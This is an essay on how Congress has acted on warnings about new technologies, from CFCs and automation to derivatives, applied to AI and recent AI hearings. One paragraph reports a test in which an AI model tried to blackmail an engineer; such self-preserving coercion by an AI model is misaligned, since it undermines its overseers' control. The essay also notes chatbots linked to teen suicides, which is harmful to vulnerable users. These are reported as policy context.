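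The Research Council reported in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what molecule-by-molecule manufacturing might achieve. Drexler had written in 2004 that such manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that a runaway machine of that kind was unlikely to arise by accident. Colvin's worry gained support in 2008, when researchers injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation much like that from asbestos. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic. The EPA used its existing powers over new chemicals to demand tests of some nanotubes, and in 2017 it required companies to report what they knew about many nanoscale materials.

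### Why Congress acted on some forecasts

Five explanations might account for the difference. The table separates the two physical dangers of nanotechnology because witnesses in 2003 had much better evidence for one than for the other.

| | CFCs in spray cans | Year 2000 bug | Toxic nanoparticles | Self-replicating machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes, mostly confirmed | Yes, and easy to test | In part | Disputed |
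| Fixed date | No | Yes | No | No |
| Familiar injury | Skin cancer | Missed payments, power cuts | Possibly lung disease | No |
| Cheap substitute | Yes | No, but owners kept their systems | Not known | Nothing to replace |
| Expert agreement | On the cause, not the timing | Broad, with some skeptics | That research was needed | No |
| Outcome | Ban | Repairs and two liability laws | Research | One-time study |

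A fixed date made the year 2000 bug unusually easy to handle, though Congress and the agencies acted on CFCs without one. Slate cites the Australian researchers John Phillimore and Aidan Davison, who point out that the problem would be over after one day and computer owners were used to constant upgrades. In *A precautionary tale* (2002), they also note that the companies and governments demanding precaution against the bug routinely opposed it on environmental issues.

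Expert agreement mattered less than one would expect. In 1976 the academy told the agencies they could wait, but they acted anyway. Experts agreed on how ozone was lost, but not on whether self-replicating machines were possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Colvin's university, said the machines Drexler described could not exist, and the two men published an angry exchange two days before the president signed the nanotechnology act.

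The availability of cheap substitutes best explains when lawmakers acted early. In the ozone case, a CFC molecule from a refrigerator destroys as much ozone as one from a can of deodorant, and the same scientists testified about both. Yet the government banned CFCs in deodorant sprays in 1978 and did not restrict them in refrigerators for another decade. This was partly because spray cans released far more gas, and released it at once. But people could also give up spray cans easily, while households needed refrigerators and no good replacement for the coolant was ready.

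Repairing the year 2000 bug was expensive, but the people who paid for the repairs were also the people whose computers would have failed, and they could go on using the repaired systems. Lawmakers seem to act on a forecast when the remedy lets the businesses concerned carry on.

The committees' jurisdictions could also explain the different outcomes. Rogers's subcommittee had jurisdiction over public health and clean air, so it could turn a forecast into regulation. Boehlert's committee could authorize research, and it responded to every warning it heard with research. If Colvin had testified before a committee that wrote chemical safety law, she might have got a testing requirement. With only three cases, it is hard to separate the effect of jurisdiction from that of cheap substitutes.

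### AI catastrophe as a forecast

Loss of human control over AI looks more like the self-replicating machines than like CFCs. Researchers can describe how it might happen and have observed in tests some of the behavior involved, but they disagree widely about how likely it is. It has no known date and resembles no familiar injury. The remedy would also be costly, because the danger comes from the same abilities that companies are selling. Judging by these cases, Congress would order studies and reports. In a sense it already has. In the 2003 act, it told the nanotechnology program to consider the development of artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity", but no regulation followed.

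AI help with making a biological weapon is closer to the case of the spray can. Lawmakers know what an epidemic is, and specialists largely agree on how a weapon could cause one. A company can block such help without losing many customers. If Congress acts on any catastrophic AI risk before a disaster, it will most likely be this one, and the restriction would probably leave more valuable uses alone, as the limits on spray cans did with refrigerators.

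AI developers would be under less pressure to prevent a catastrophe than companies were to make year 2000 repairs. A company with a faulty payroll system expected to suffer the failure itself and then pay for it in court. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, and the damages could far exceed what any developer could pay. AI companies might still ask for a law like the one of 1998, which protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about year 2000 faults.

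AI also differs from all three cases. CFCs were the same molecules in 1985 as in 1974, so a slow government was still studying the right thing. An AI model described to a committee may be out of date before the committee reports. Foreign competition also matters more for AI. The United States banned CFC sprays while most of Europe and Japan were still cautious about doing so, and nobody feared that the ban would give Japan a strategic advantage. A member of Congress who proposes to restrict AI has to answer the objection that China would gain one.

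Acting early may be easier with AI because the people who build it have warned of catastrophe, which DuPont never did about CFCs. Testers can also look for dangerous behavior in a model before its release, much as Chrysler turned its clocks forward to check for the year 2000 bug, rather than wait for damage to appear as it did in the ozone layer. Showing lawmakers such behavior in a test could persuade those who would ignore a theory.

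A precaution would be harder to keep in place once it had worked. After New Year's Day 2000, many people decided that the bug had been a hoax. Davison told Slate that someone who avoids a problem has no evidence of having done so. If Congress restricted advanced AI and nothing terrible happened for ten years, opponents could cite that as proof that the rules were never needed.

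## What becomes of warnings about jobs and financial losses: automation and derivatives

Witnesses who warn of lost jobs or lost money have an advantage over those who warned of thinning ozone or self-copying machines, because every lawmaker has met someone who lost a job. Yet Congress held hearings on the fear of automation in the 1950s and the fear of financial contracts known as derivatives in the 1990s, and did not respond to either by regulating. It responded to automation with training courses and a study commission, and to derivatives with a law that kept regulators out until a financial crisis forced a reversal.

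### The automation hearings of 1955

In October 1955 a subcommittee under Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, held what it described as the first congressional hearings on automation. It belonged to the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, a House and Senate committee that studied the economy but could not write bills. The subcommittee's report, *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), lists 27 witnesses over nine days. Thirteen came from companies and six from unions, and none of the 27 testified as a worker who had lost a job to a machine.

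The word "automation" was too new for standard dictionaries, so the subcommittee used it broadly. It thought the essential element was feedback, in which sensors send information back to an earlier stage of the machinery so that it can correct for problems such as a worn tool.

Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, gave the bleakest forecast. According to Time's *Automation*, he testified that 41 workers on an automatic engine-block line did a job that had once taken 117. He expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices, and he warned of "mass unemployment" unless the administration began to plan, but he did not propose slowing automation.

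Outside the hearings, the steel executive Benjamin Fairless called such warnings "vicious propaganda". He said a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908, at 1955 wages, would cost more than $65,000, and asked how many jobs Detroit would have at that price. Company witnesses told Patman's subcommittee they expected new products to create so much demand that the 40-hour week would hardly shorten, and some foresaw a shortage of workers. Union witnesses expected a much shorter week. Some people hoped for 30 to 35 hours, though the subcommittee suspected that others predicted this because they feared a lack of work.

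The subcommittee mostly agreed with the companies, but it warned against relying on new industries such as electronics to absorb displaced workers, since those industries would also be highly automated. It put more faith in services, because television factories supported repairmen in every town. It thought automation would directly affect only a small part of the labor force and would largely spare shipping clerks, salesmen and people in finance. For many clerks, that forecast was too optimistic once offices adopted computers.

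It also took the harm to workers seriously. Its report describes automation in Detroit causing unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, and diesel engines taking work away from railroad towns such as Altoona, Pennsylvania. But it found a shortage of scientists and technicians "most disturbing." Witnesses at the hearing on lost jobs also raised the danger of falling behind the Soviet Union, which they said was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States.

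The subcommittee proposed no broad legislation. The Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to pursue high employment, and no witness from the unions or the companies had opposed automation. The subcommittee recommended better schools, better statistics and a more useful public employment service. It also asked companies to count the cost of retraining against the savings from new machines, but did not propose a law requiring this.

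### Retraining and a commission

Patman's subcommittee was optimistic, but it noted that automation was arriving in prosperous times and that a recession could greatly magnify the pain. Two recessions followed, and unemployment reached 7.1 percent in May 1961. Early the next year, President Kennedy told reporters that the main domestic challenge of the decade was to keep people employed as machines replaced workers.

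In March 1962 President Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which authorized about $435 million over three years. The act paid for courses and living allowances for unemployed workers, and it ordered the secretary of labor to study the effects of automation. It placed no obligations on companies that replaced workers with machines. As the economy recovered and experienced workers found jobs, officials redirected the program toward young people and the poor.

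Concern about automation continued. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) includes a July 1964 hearing on proposals for a national commission on automation. Congress created the commission the following month, and its members included Reuther, the head of IBM and the economist Robert Solow.

In February 1966 the commission reported that output per hour of work had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since the war, up from about 2 percent before it, so technology had sped up. But it concluded that total demand for goods mainly determined how many people were unemployed, while technology helped determine which people and towns were affected. It proposed half a million public service jobs, a minimum family income, and two free years of schooling after high school. Reuther and two other union members complained that the report lacked urgency. Unemployment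 had fallen below 4 percent by then, and Congress did not take up the jobs or the income guarantee that year.

### Was retraining enough?

The aggregate numbers support Congress's response. Mass unemployment did not come, and a limit on labor-saving machines would have kept goods expensive and left American factories behind foreign ones. Lawmakers would also have had to decide which machines were too productive, and no witness in 1955 offered a test for that.

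Congress let new machines go ahead even when workers resisted them. Diesel locomotives had no boiler fires to tend, but railroad unions fought to keep firemen on them, and some states required full crews by law. In 1963 Congress ordered arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators let railroads abolish about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard work but protected men with long service.

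The policy was weak because its gains and losses went to different people. Cheaper cars did not help a laid-off machinist of 55 pay his mortgage, and the courses helped the average trainee only a little. In *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings* (1978), the economist Orley Ashenfelter compared people who began the federal courses in 1964 with other workers. He estimated that men earned $150 to $500 a year more at first, but that perhaps half of this gain remained after five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year and kept it. These estimates are uncertain because people often enroll just after their earnings drop, and some would have recovered without training.

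Unemployment fell in the mid-1960s much more because of a growing economy, a large tax cut and then spending on the Vietnam War than because of retraining, so the fall is also poor evidence that retraining worked. Patman's subcommittee had asked companies to use some of their savings from automation to pay for the workers they displaced. Congress had good reason not to restrict the machines, but much less reason to let companies keep the savings without paying for those workers.

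### Who loses from trade

The lack of opposition to automation in 1955 may have reflected real agreement, or it may have reflected who was invited to testify. Trade agreements, like labor-saving machines, lower prices for many people and cost some of them their jobs. *Exports, Jobs, Growth!* (Lee and Osgood, 2019) found that committee chairs' choice of witnesses steered testimony on these agreements away from the question of who would lose.

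A chair who does this need not suppress anything. Exporters can testify truthfully about the sales they expect, but a member who reads the record will learn far more about foreign markets than about a factory that may close. Trade may be an extreme case because Congress usually votes on these agreements without amending them, so a chair who supports one has little use for suggested changes and a strong reason to build a majority. A study of testimony also cannot show that other witnesses would have changed the vote.

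Congress passed the Trade Expansion Act in the same year as the training act. It offered cash and retraining to workers displaced by imports, but its eligibility tests were so strict that no workers qualified until 1969.

### What a derivative is

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price or rate of something else. *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (Born, 1998) gives the example of a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. The company can agree to a swap, in which it pays a bank a fixed rate and receives the variable rate. Suppose the loan is $100 million and the fixed rate is 6 percent. If the market rate rises to 8 percent, the bank owes the company a net $2 million a year, which covers the extra interest. If the rate falls to 4 percent, the company owes the bank $2 million a year. The $100 million, which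 traders call the notional amount, never changes hands in the swap.

Traders can buy and sell some derivatives on a public exchange, where a clearinghouse stands between the two sides and pays if one of them cannot. They negotiate others privately, or "over the counter", and each side bears the risk that the other cannot pay. By mid-1997 the notional amount of just three kinds of private contract was $28.7 trillion. The sum at stake was much smaller. Born estimated it at about $860 billion, using a rule of thumb from Congress's auditors that the market value of such contracts was about 3 percent of the notional amount.

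Derivatives could cause both catastrophe and familiar economic harm, and the familiar harm had already happened. Procter & Gamble and a greeting card company lost heavily on swaps in the mid-1990s and accused their bank of fraud, and Orange County, California, went bankrupt after its treasurer bet that interest rates would fall. These cases had victims, dollar amounts and laws that applied to them.

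The catastrophic kind of loss was a chain of failures. If a dealer with thousands of contracts collapses, all the firms that relied on it lose their protection at once, and some may then be unable to pay the firms that relied on them. *From bombs to boons* (Lockwood, 2020) describes a 1992 *Institutional Investor* article about a hypothetical crisis in which derivatives spread a containable loss through the whole financial system. That January, Gerald Corrigan, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had publicly warned bankers about swaps. In 1994, Congress's auditors concluded that the sudden failure of a large dealer could endanger others, including federally insured banks.

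Lockwood argues that regulators understood this danger but gradually came to see derivatives as a way to manage risk. A 1993 report by market participants reassured many of them, and in 1994 Corrigan, who had moved to Goldman Sachs, told a House subcommittee that the danger had fallen. When firms later lost money, officials blamed reckless traders or weak management.

### Born against the other regulators

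Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency whose governing statute grew out of laws on grain trading. On May 7, 1998, the CFTC published questions about private derivatives. It asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades. Born insisted that the agency had not decided on any answers and already had the authority to ask.

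The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission responded by jointly proposing a law to stop her. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, quotes notes from an April meeting, which already recorded a worry that the market might move to London.

The House banking committee took testimony on July 24. The bill before it would have required the CFTC to get the treasury secretary's permission before proposing any rule on swaps. Treasury official John Hawke presented the three agencies' own proposal. A bank regulator saw no need for significant changes and complained that Born's questions invited legal uncertainty, according to a news release from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC 1998).

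Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, made the fullest case against her in *The regulation of OTC derivatives* (Greenspan, 1998). He argued that Congress had written the commodities law to stop traders from cornering the grain supply and to protect small investors. He said that nobody could corner the supply of dollars or government bonds, that the parties to swaps were professionals who checked each other's finances, and that dealers feared for their reputations. He conceded that losses would "mushroom" in the next downturn but saw no reason to doubt the market's stability.

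Most of this was true of fraud and market manipulation, the harms the old law covered, but it did not address the danger of one failure causing others. A professional could judge whether one dealer was sound, but not how much that dealer owed to everyone else, because nobody had to report it. Greenspan, Born's main opponent, had said in May that no one would know how vulnerable the structure was until a real test came, and Born quoted this to the committee.

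Born also pointed out that the agencies opposing her had an interest in the outcome. At a House agriculture hearing in June, the same three had proposed dividing the CFTC's jurisdiction over these contracts among themselves. She told the banking committee that the House bill it was considering would leave no regulator able to respond to an emergency in the part of the market that only the CFTC oversaw.

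### A near miss

Two months later, in September 1998, Born gained an example to cite when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that invested for wealthy clients, nearly collapsed after Russia defaulted on its debt. The New York Fed urged the fund's lenders to save it, and they put in about $3.6 billion. Born told the House banking committee on October 1 that the fund had less than $1 billion of capital left and derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion (CFTC, 1998).

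Born said the fund's positions were as much as 1,300 times its capital, and compared such borrowing to the speculation that contributed to the Great Depression. Her ratio exaggerates the danger because it divides the notional amount of the contracts by capital that losses had already shrunk. Using Lockwood's figure of $4.7 billion for the fund's capital, the ratio is about 266. If the contracts were worth 3 percent of their notional amount, as under the auditors' rule, they were worth about $37 billion, or eight times that capital. That was still far more than the fund could cover, and no federal agency had known.

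Congress still attached a ban on new CFTC swap rules, lasting until March 30, 1999, to a farm spending bill. Greenspan told the House that a transfer of wealth between sophisticated traders need not concern the central bank if it left the wider system unharmed. Because the rescue had worked, both sides could cite it, Born as a wake-up call and her opponents as evidence that the banks could handle a failure.

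Born left office in 1999. Her successor joined the other agencies in a report that found no compelling evidence of problems with swaps that would justify regulating them under the commodities law. The agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, had requested the report. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, the agriculture committee's chairman said the request followed the turmoil of 1998 and the prospect that the CFTC might regulate on its own.

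The resulting bill's stated purposes, according to the Congressional Record's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), were to promote legal certainty, enhance competition and "reduce systemic risk". Systemic risk was the chain of failures Born had warned about. Supporters believed that clear rules on which contracts courts would enforce, and legal permission for clearinghouses, would make the market safer. The House passed the bill 377–4, and it became law in December 2000. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, calls it the most significant change to the commodities law in 25 years. The act kept most private derivatives outside the authority of both the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

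### The crisis and the 2010 law

The insurer American International Group (AIG) became the leading example of what the law had left out. It sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. The swaps worked much like insurance, but an insurer must hold reserves against the policies it sells, and AIG set aside almost nothing for the swaps. When American house prices fell, buyers who held swaps on mortgage debt demanded collateral that AIG did not have. In September 2008 the government began a rescue of AIG, to which it eventually committed up to $182 billion. Unemployment reached 10 percent the next year. Millions of people who had never heard of a swap suffered the familiar harms of losing a job or a home.

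According to Insurance Journal (2011), the federal commission that investigated the crisis blamed AIG's poor risk management and the deregulation of derivatives, which had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing the swaps. Four of the commission's ten members dissented, and one of them, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy instead. The dissenters had a point, since the mortgage losses would have occurred with or without derivatives. Rules of the kind Born asked about probably would not have prevented a recession. But if AIG had been required to post collateral when it sold the swaps, it would have had to sell far fewer. The commission also noted that AIG had run its swaps business from London and chosen a weak American regulator, so Greenspan's allies were right that firms seek out lenient rules.

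At a hearing on October 23, 2008, Greenspan said of his view of markets, "Yes, I found a flaw" (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2008). CBS News reports that he admitted being "partially" wrong about derivatives.

Gary Gensler, a later CFTC chairman, told the crisis commission that derivatives had "played a central role" in the crisis (Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). That month Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which brought the private swaps market under federal regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. The act required the most common contracts to go through clearinghouses and trades to be reported. In 1998 Born had asked about clearing, capital, record-keeping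 and reporting, so Congress responded to the disaster with remedies that somebody had already worked on, as it had after thalidomide.

### Attention, spending and regulation

The claim that familiar economic harms win lawmakers' attention is true of both cases, but attention did not settle what Congress did next.

| Warning | Attention | Spending | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost to automation, 1955–1966 | Hearings and a national commission | Courses and allowances for the unemployed | None on the machines |
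| Losses from derivatives, 1992–2000 | Repeated hearings and official reports | None | Congress reduced regulators' powers |
| Losses from derivatives, 2008–2010 | Hearings and an inquiry commission | Rescues of AIG and banks | Clearing and reporting rules |

A committee can easily draw attention to a problem, and Patman's subcommittee could do so even though it had no power to write bills. Spending is harder, but it spreads the cost across all taxpayers and gives no company a strong reason to object. Regulation puts the cost on an industry that can afford lobbyists, and it needs a regulator who wants the power and whom other regulators will not block. Born wanted the power, but other regulators blocked her.

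Familiar harms can still lead to rules without a disaster, as they did in the 1970 law on credit reports. That law corrected errors in the reports without restricting lending. A limit on automation, by contrast, would have taken away the savings that made the machines worth buying, and strict rules on swaps threatened a very profitable business.

### What to expect for AI and jobs

Lawmakers will probably talk about job losses from AI more than almost any other harm, and witnesses have raised them often since 2023. If the pattern of 1955 to 1966 holds, spending will depend more on unemployment figures than on forecasts. Congress would pay for training, order better statistics, and perhaps make companies report how many workers they replace. It would be very unlikely to forbid companies to replace workers. Exceptions are most likely in occupations whose unions can stop work, though the protection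 that railroad firemen won did not last.

Competition with China could also draw attention away from job losses, as concern about the Soviet Union's engineers did in 1955. A committee that starts by examining displaced workers may end up recommending more AI training and more research, arguing that falling behind would eliminate even more jobs.

Retraining may be a poor remedy for job losses caused by AI, however. It helps only if there is other work to train for, and Patman's subcommittee expected that work to be in services, offices and the professions. AI systems can do much of that work too. If they displaced people in many occupations at once, retraining would help few of them, and Congress would be more likely to reconsider the income guarantee it passed over in 1966.

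A sudden collapse in employment, or a market crash caused by AI systems trading with one another, would be an economic catastrophe, as the 2008 financial crisis was. Lawmakers could easily imagine such a danger, but the derivatives case suggests that they would accept assurances from the industry and friendly regulators until it happened. Any regulator who asked AI companies for information beforehand would need allies in the Treasury and the Commerce Department as well as in Congress.

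## What lawmakers have been told about AI since 2023

In 1998 senior financial regulators asked Congress to block new rules on derivatives. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a Senate hearing for rules on his own products. Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois said he was hearing "stop me before I innovate again", whereas many of his colleagues had built careers on telling government to get out of the way.

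### Jobs, elections and Altman's worst fear

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had questioned Frances Haugen about Facebook two years earlier, and he said Congress had failed to act on social media in time. He opened the hearing by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. AI software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

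Blumenthal listed harms he thought were already visible, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. His "biggest nightmare", though, was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

The three witnesses in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) wanted different things. Altman thought the benefits of OpenAI's tools already far outweighed the risks, but he suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded AI companies, was the most alarmed. He warned of persuasive lies on a scale that would threaten elections. He also described a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide, and another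 that had advised a user, who was pretending to be a girl of 13, on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a man of 31. He asked for a Cabinet-level agency and an international research body on AI safety.

Blumenthal then read out an old sentence of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman predicted that better jobs would appear, and Montgomery talked about training. The discussion stayed on jobs for several minutes until Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways.

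Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, but his questions were about elections and advertising. He had read a paper showing that a language model trained on a group's news sources could predict its survey answers, and he feared that campaigns or foreign governments would use such predictions to steer voters. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that OpenAI had trained a music program on Garth Brooks's songs. In a memo the same day, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) listed the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security.

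### The problem of control

On July 25 the subcommittee heard from three people who took catastrophe more seriously. They were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Russell asked how people could forever keep power over entities that would eventually become more powerful than they are (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI Regulation*, 2023).

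This time the senators discussed extinction. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on an online forum where many readers worry about AI, was meant to be a handful of quotations on the subject, but it grew much longer because the subject kept coming up. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised members and witnesses for discussing extinction, while noting that they also talked about privacy, misinformation and jobs. The group campaigns on catastrophic risk, so it had reason to emphasize that part of the hearing.

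The two senators' press releases give a better idea of what they wanted voters to notice. Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* begins its account of his questions with threats to elections. Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) highlights his questions about supply chains, AI-related jobs moving abroad, and large companies' role in smaller AI firms.

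Bengio and Russell had signed a public letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal told the hearing that he did not expect a pause, and compared the industry to a gold rush without enough law enforcers.

### One scholar's reading of six hearings

The subcommittee held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, and Leach analyzed all of them, about 15 hours of testimony. The last four covered legislation, journalism, faked election material and the views of industry insiders. Executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with a law professor, testified at the third hearing, according to Miller (2023) in *Transcript*.

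Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a general belief about AI and grouped them into themes. She looked especially for beliefs that helped the industry or relied on older ideas of technological progress.

She writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but her figures are inconsistent. Her text gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and as 16 in another, ten of them from industry. Her appendix lists 21:

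| Category in Leach's appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Industry combined with academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly in industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| News and broadcasting | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Industry's share is therefore 38 percent on the narrowest count and 62 percent if it includes everyone with a past or present connection. To say that the subcommittee heard "overwhelmingly" from industry is too strong, particularly since the two former insiders, Helen Toner and William Saunders, came to criticize it. Still, the chairman's greatest fear was mass unemployment, and the subcommittee heard from no union in six hearings.

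Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators adopted. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman was careful to tell the senators that AI systems could not yet cure cancer. Two months later, Blumenthal included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that senators dropped the industry's own qualifications, and this example supports her.

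Another belief was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey used the same metaphor. Leach thinks this belief made a pause or a limit on development seem pointless before anyone had examined either.

Leach calls the remaining belief AI nationalism, the idea that American companies are building AI with American values and must stay ahead of China. One chief executive urged the senators to keep to a "market-driven approach" and avoid China's rules. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried that China would build AI to strengthen its Communist Party.

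The order of events does not always fit the claim that industry taught senators these beliefs. Booker used the genie metaphor in May 2023, four months before Dally did, and Coons raised China at that same first hearing. Altman had told the senators that day that American leadership was critical, so they may have learned some of these beliefs from him, but many politicians had been talking about a technology race with China for years.

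The study has other limits. One person chose and coded the passages, and she does not report how often each belief came up or how often a senator disputed it. She also starts from the settled opinion that the technology will never live up to the promises made for it. She concludes that the hearings obscured or ignored existing harms such as discrimination and energy use, yet Blumenthal named housing discrimination in his first speech, and Marcus mentioned the climate impact of training models. Her study is good evidence of which assumptions senators shared with industry, but weaker evidence of where senators got them.

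### Closed forums and open hearings

Much of what senators heard about AI in 2023 never entered the public record. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organized nine private "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives and others briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither the press nor the public could test the executives' claims. They add that the resulting report emphasized funding for AI and included little on safeguards.

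Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run an advocacy group on AI policy, believe the secrecy of Schumer's forums helped kill AI bills because the public never understood the need for them. That is hard to show, because the Judiciary subcommittee held its hearings in public over the same two years and did not get a licensing law either. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The secrecy did have a clear drawback, though, because the forums left no record comparable to the printed hearing record, which shows the harms Altman discussed in public and how members responded.

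In November 2023 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on the "philosophy" of AI. Adkins (2023) reports in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* that the economist Daron Acemoglu attributed more than half of the rise in American wage inequality to automation. He thought companies should design AI to help workers rather than replace them. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, the committee's senior Republican, worried that AI would take the jobs of college graduates, while Acemoglu expected blue-collar workers to suffer more. Margaret Hu, a law professor, and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, warned about surveillance and the loss of rights.

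At the automation hearings of 1955, held by the Joint Economic Committee's predecessor, unions predicted mass unemployment. The committee heard a very different message in June 2024, when Brian Miller, a hospital doctor, told members that the country lacked 78,000 nurses and 68,000 primary care physicians and that AI could take over paperwork for both professions. According to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, asked Congress for a moratorium on new AI regulation. He warned that if fear held back American AI, "then China wins". Ayanna Howard, an engineering dean, disagreed about regulation, arguing that clear rules build trust.

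### How a British committee weighed the same warnings

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) considered many of the same questions in *Large language models and generative AI*, drawing on 41 witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. It judged fears of human extinction exaggerated and thought they should not distract the government from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks, child abuse images and disinformation. But it could not rule out a catastrophe, and it recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. Much of the report covers the market power of a few companies and the use of copyrighted work without permission.

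The Lords ranked the risks in a single document, and the government had to reply to it. An American subcommittee can hear Russell in July and a broadcasters' lobby in January without ever deciding which warning matters more. Ranking the harms forces members to give reasons, but the ranking can go out of date. The Lords' emphasis on nearer dangers looks harder to justify after the events of 2026, though cyberattacks were already on their list.

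### China, children and growth

In 2025, with Republicans in control of both chambers, committees spent more time on the danger of the United States falling behind in AI. In May the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", with testimony from Altman and executives of Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. Altman, who had suggested licensing in 2023, now told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

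The House select committee on competition with China met the next month to discuss why the United States had to lead in AI. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found most of the talk predictable, but members also asked about losing control of AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described two races, one for economic and military advantage and one toward superintelligence, in which humanity was racing against time. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that winning was necessary but not enough, because "we have to get safety right".

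Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about a test in which Anthropic's model tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark told him that publishing such tests was the way to catch the problem. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that do their own research, and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii raised superintelligence but left no time for an answer. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst, said Congress could make two main mistakes, weak export controls and too much regulation.

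Mowshowitz thinks Clark understated Anthropic's worry to keep a patriotic audience. Mowshowitz wanted more alarm than Clark gave, so his judgment is partisan, but the exchange does show how a committee's purpose limits the answers witnesses give. A committee on China could hear about loss of control as something that might go wrong on the way to winning the AI race, but it would have been a strange place to suggest that nobody should race. The committee also could not write bills.

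In September 2025 Hawley, by then chairman of a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, heard testimony from parents about chatbots. Matthew Raine's son Adam had died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide at 14 after a long attachment to a character on Character.AI, a chatbot service. A mother from Texas, testifying anonymously, described her son's self-harm. A psychologist and a representative of a children's media group supported their accounts. When Marcus mentioned a chatbot and a suicide in 2023, senators did not have to respond. The parents were harder to ignore, and OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on the day they testified.

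By early 2026 some Republicans wanted to talk more about AI's benefits. Ted Budd of North Carolina led a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on March 3 called "Less Hype, More Help". According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), three of the four witnesses came from companies. Siemens reported that industrial AI had halved the time its machines stood idle. An executive of Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, cited an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 800,000 Americans a year. The co-founder of a robot maker warned about security holes in Chinese humanoid robots. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, criticized the government for missing its own goal for AI research funding.

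The hearing treated slow adoption as the main harm. Slow adoption does cause harm if the software prevents even a small share of diagnostic errors, but the companies that sell it are unreliable sources on how often it fails.

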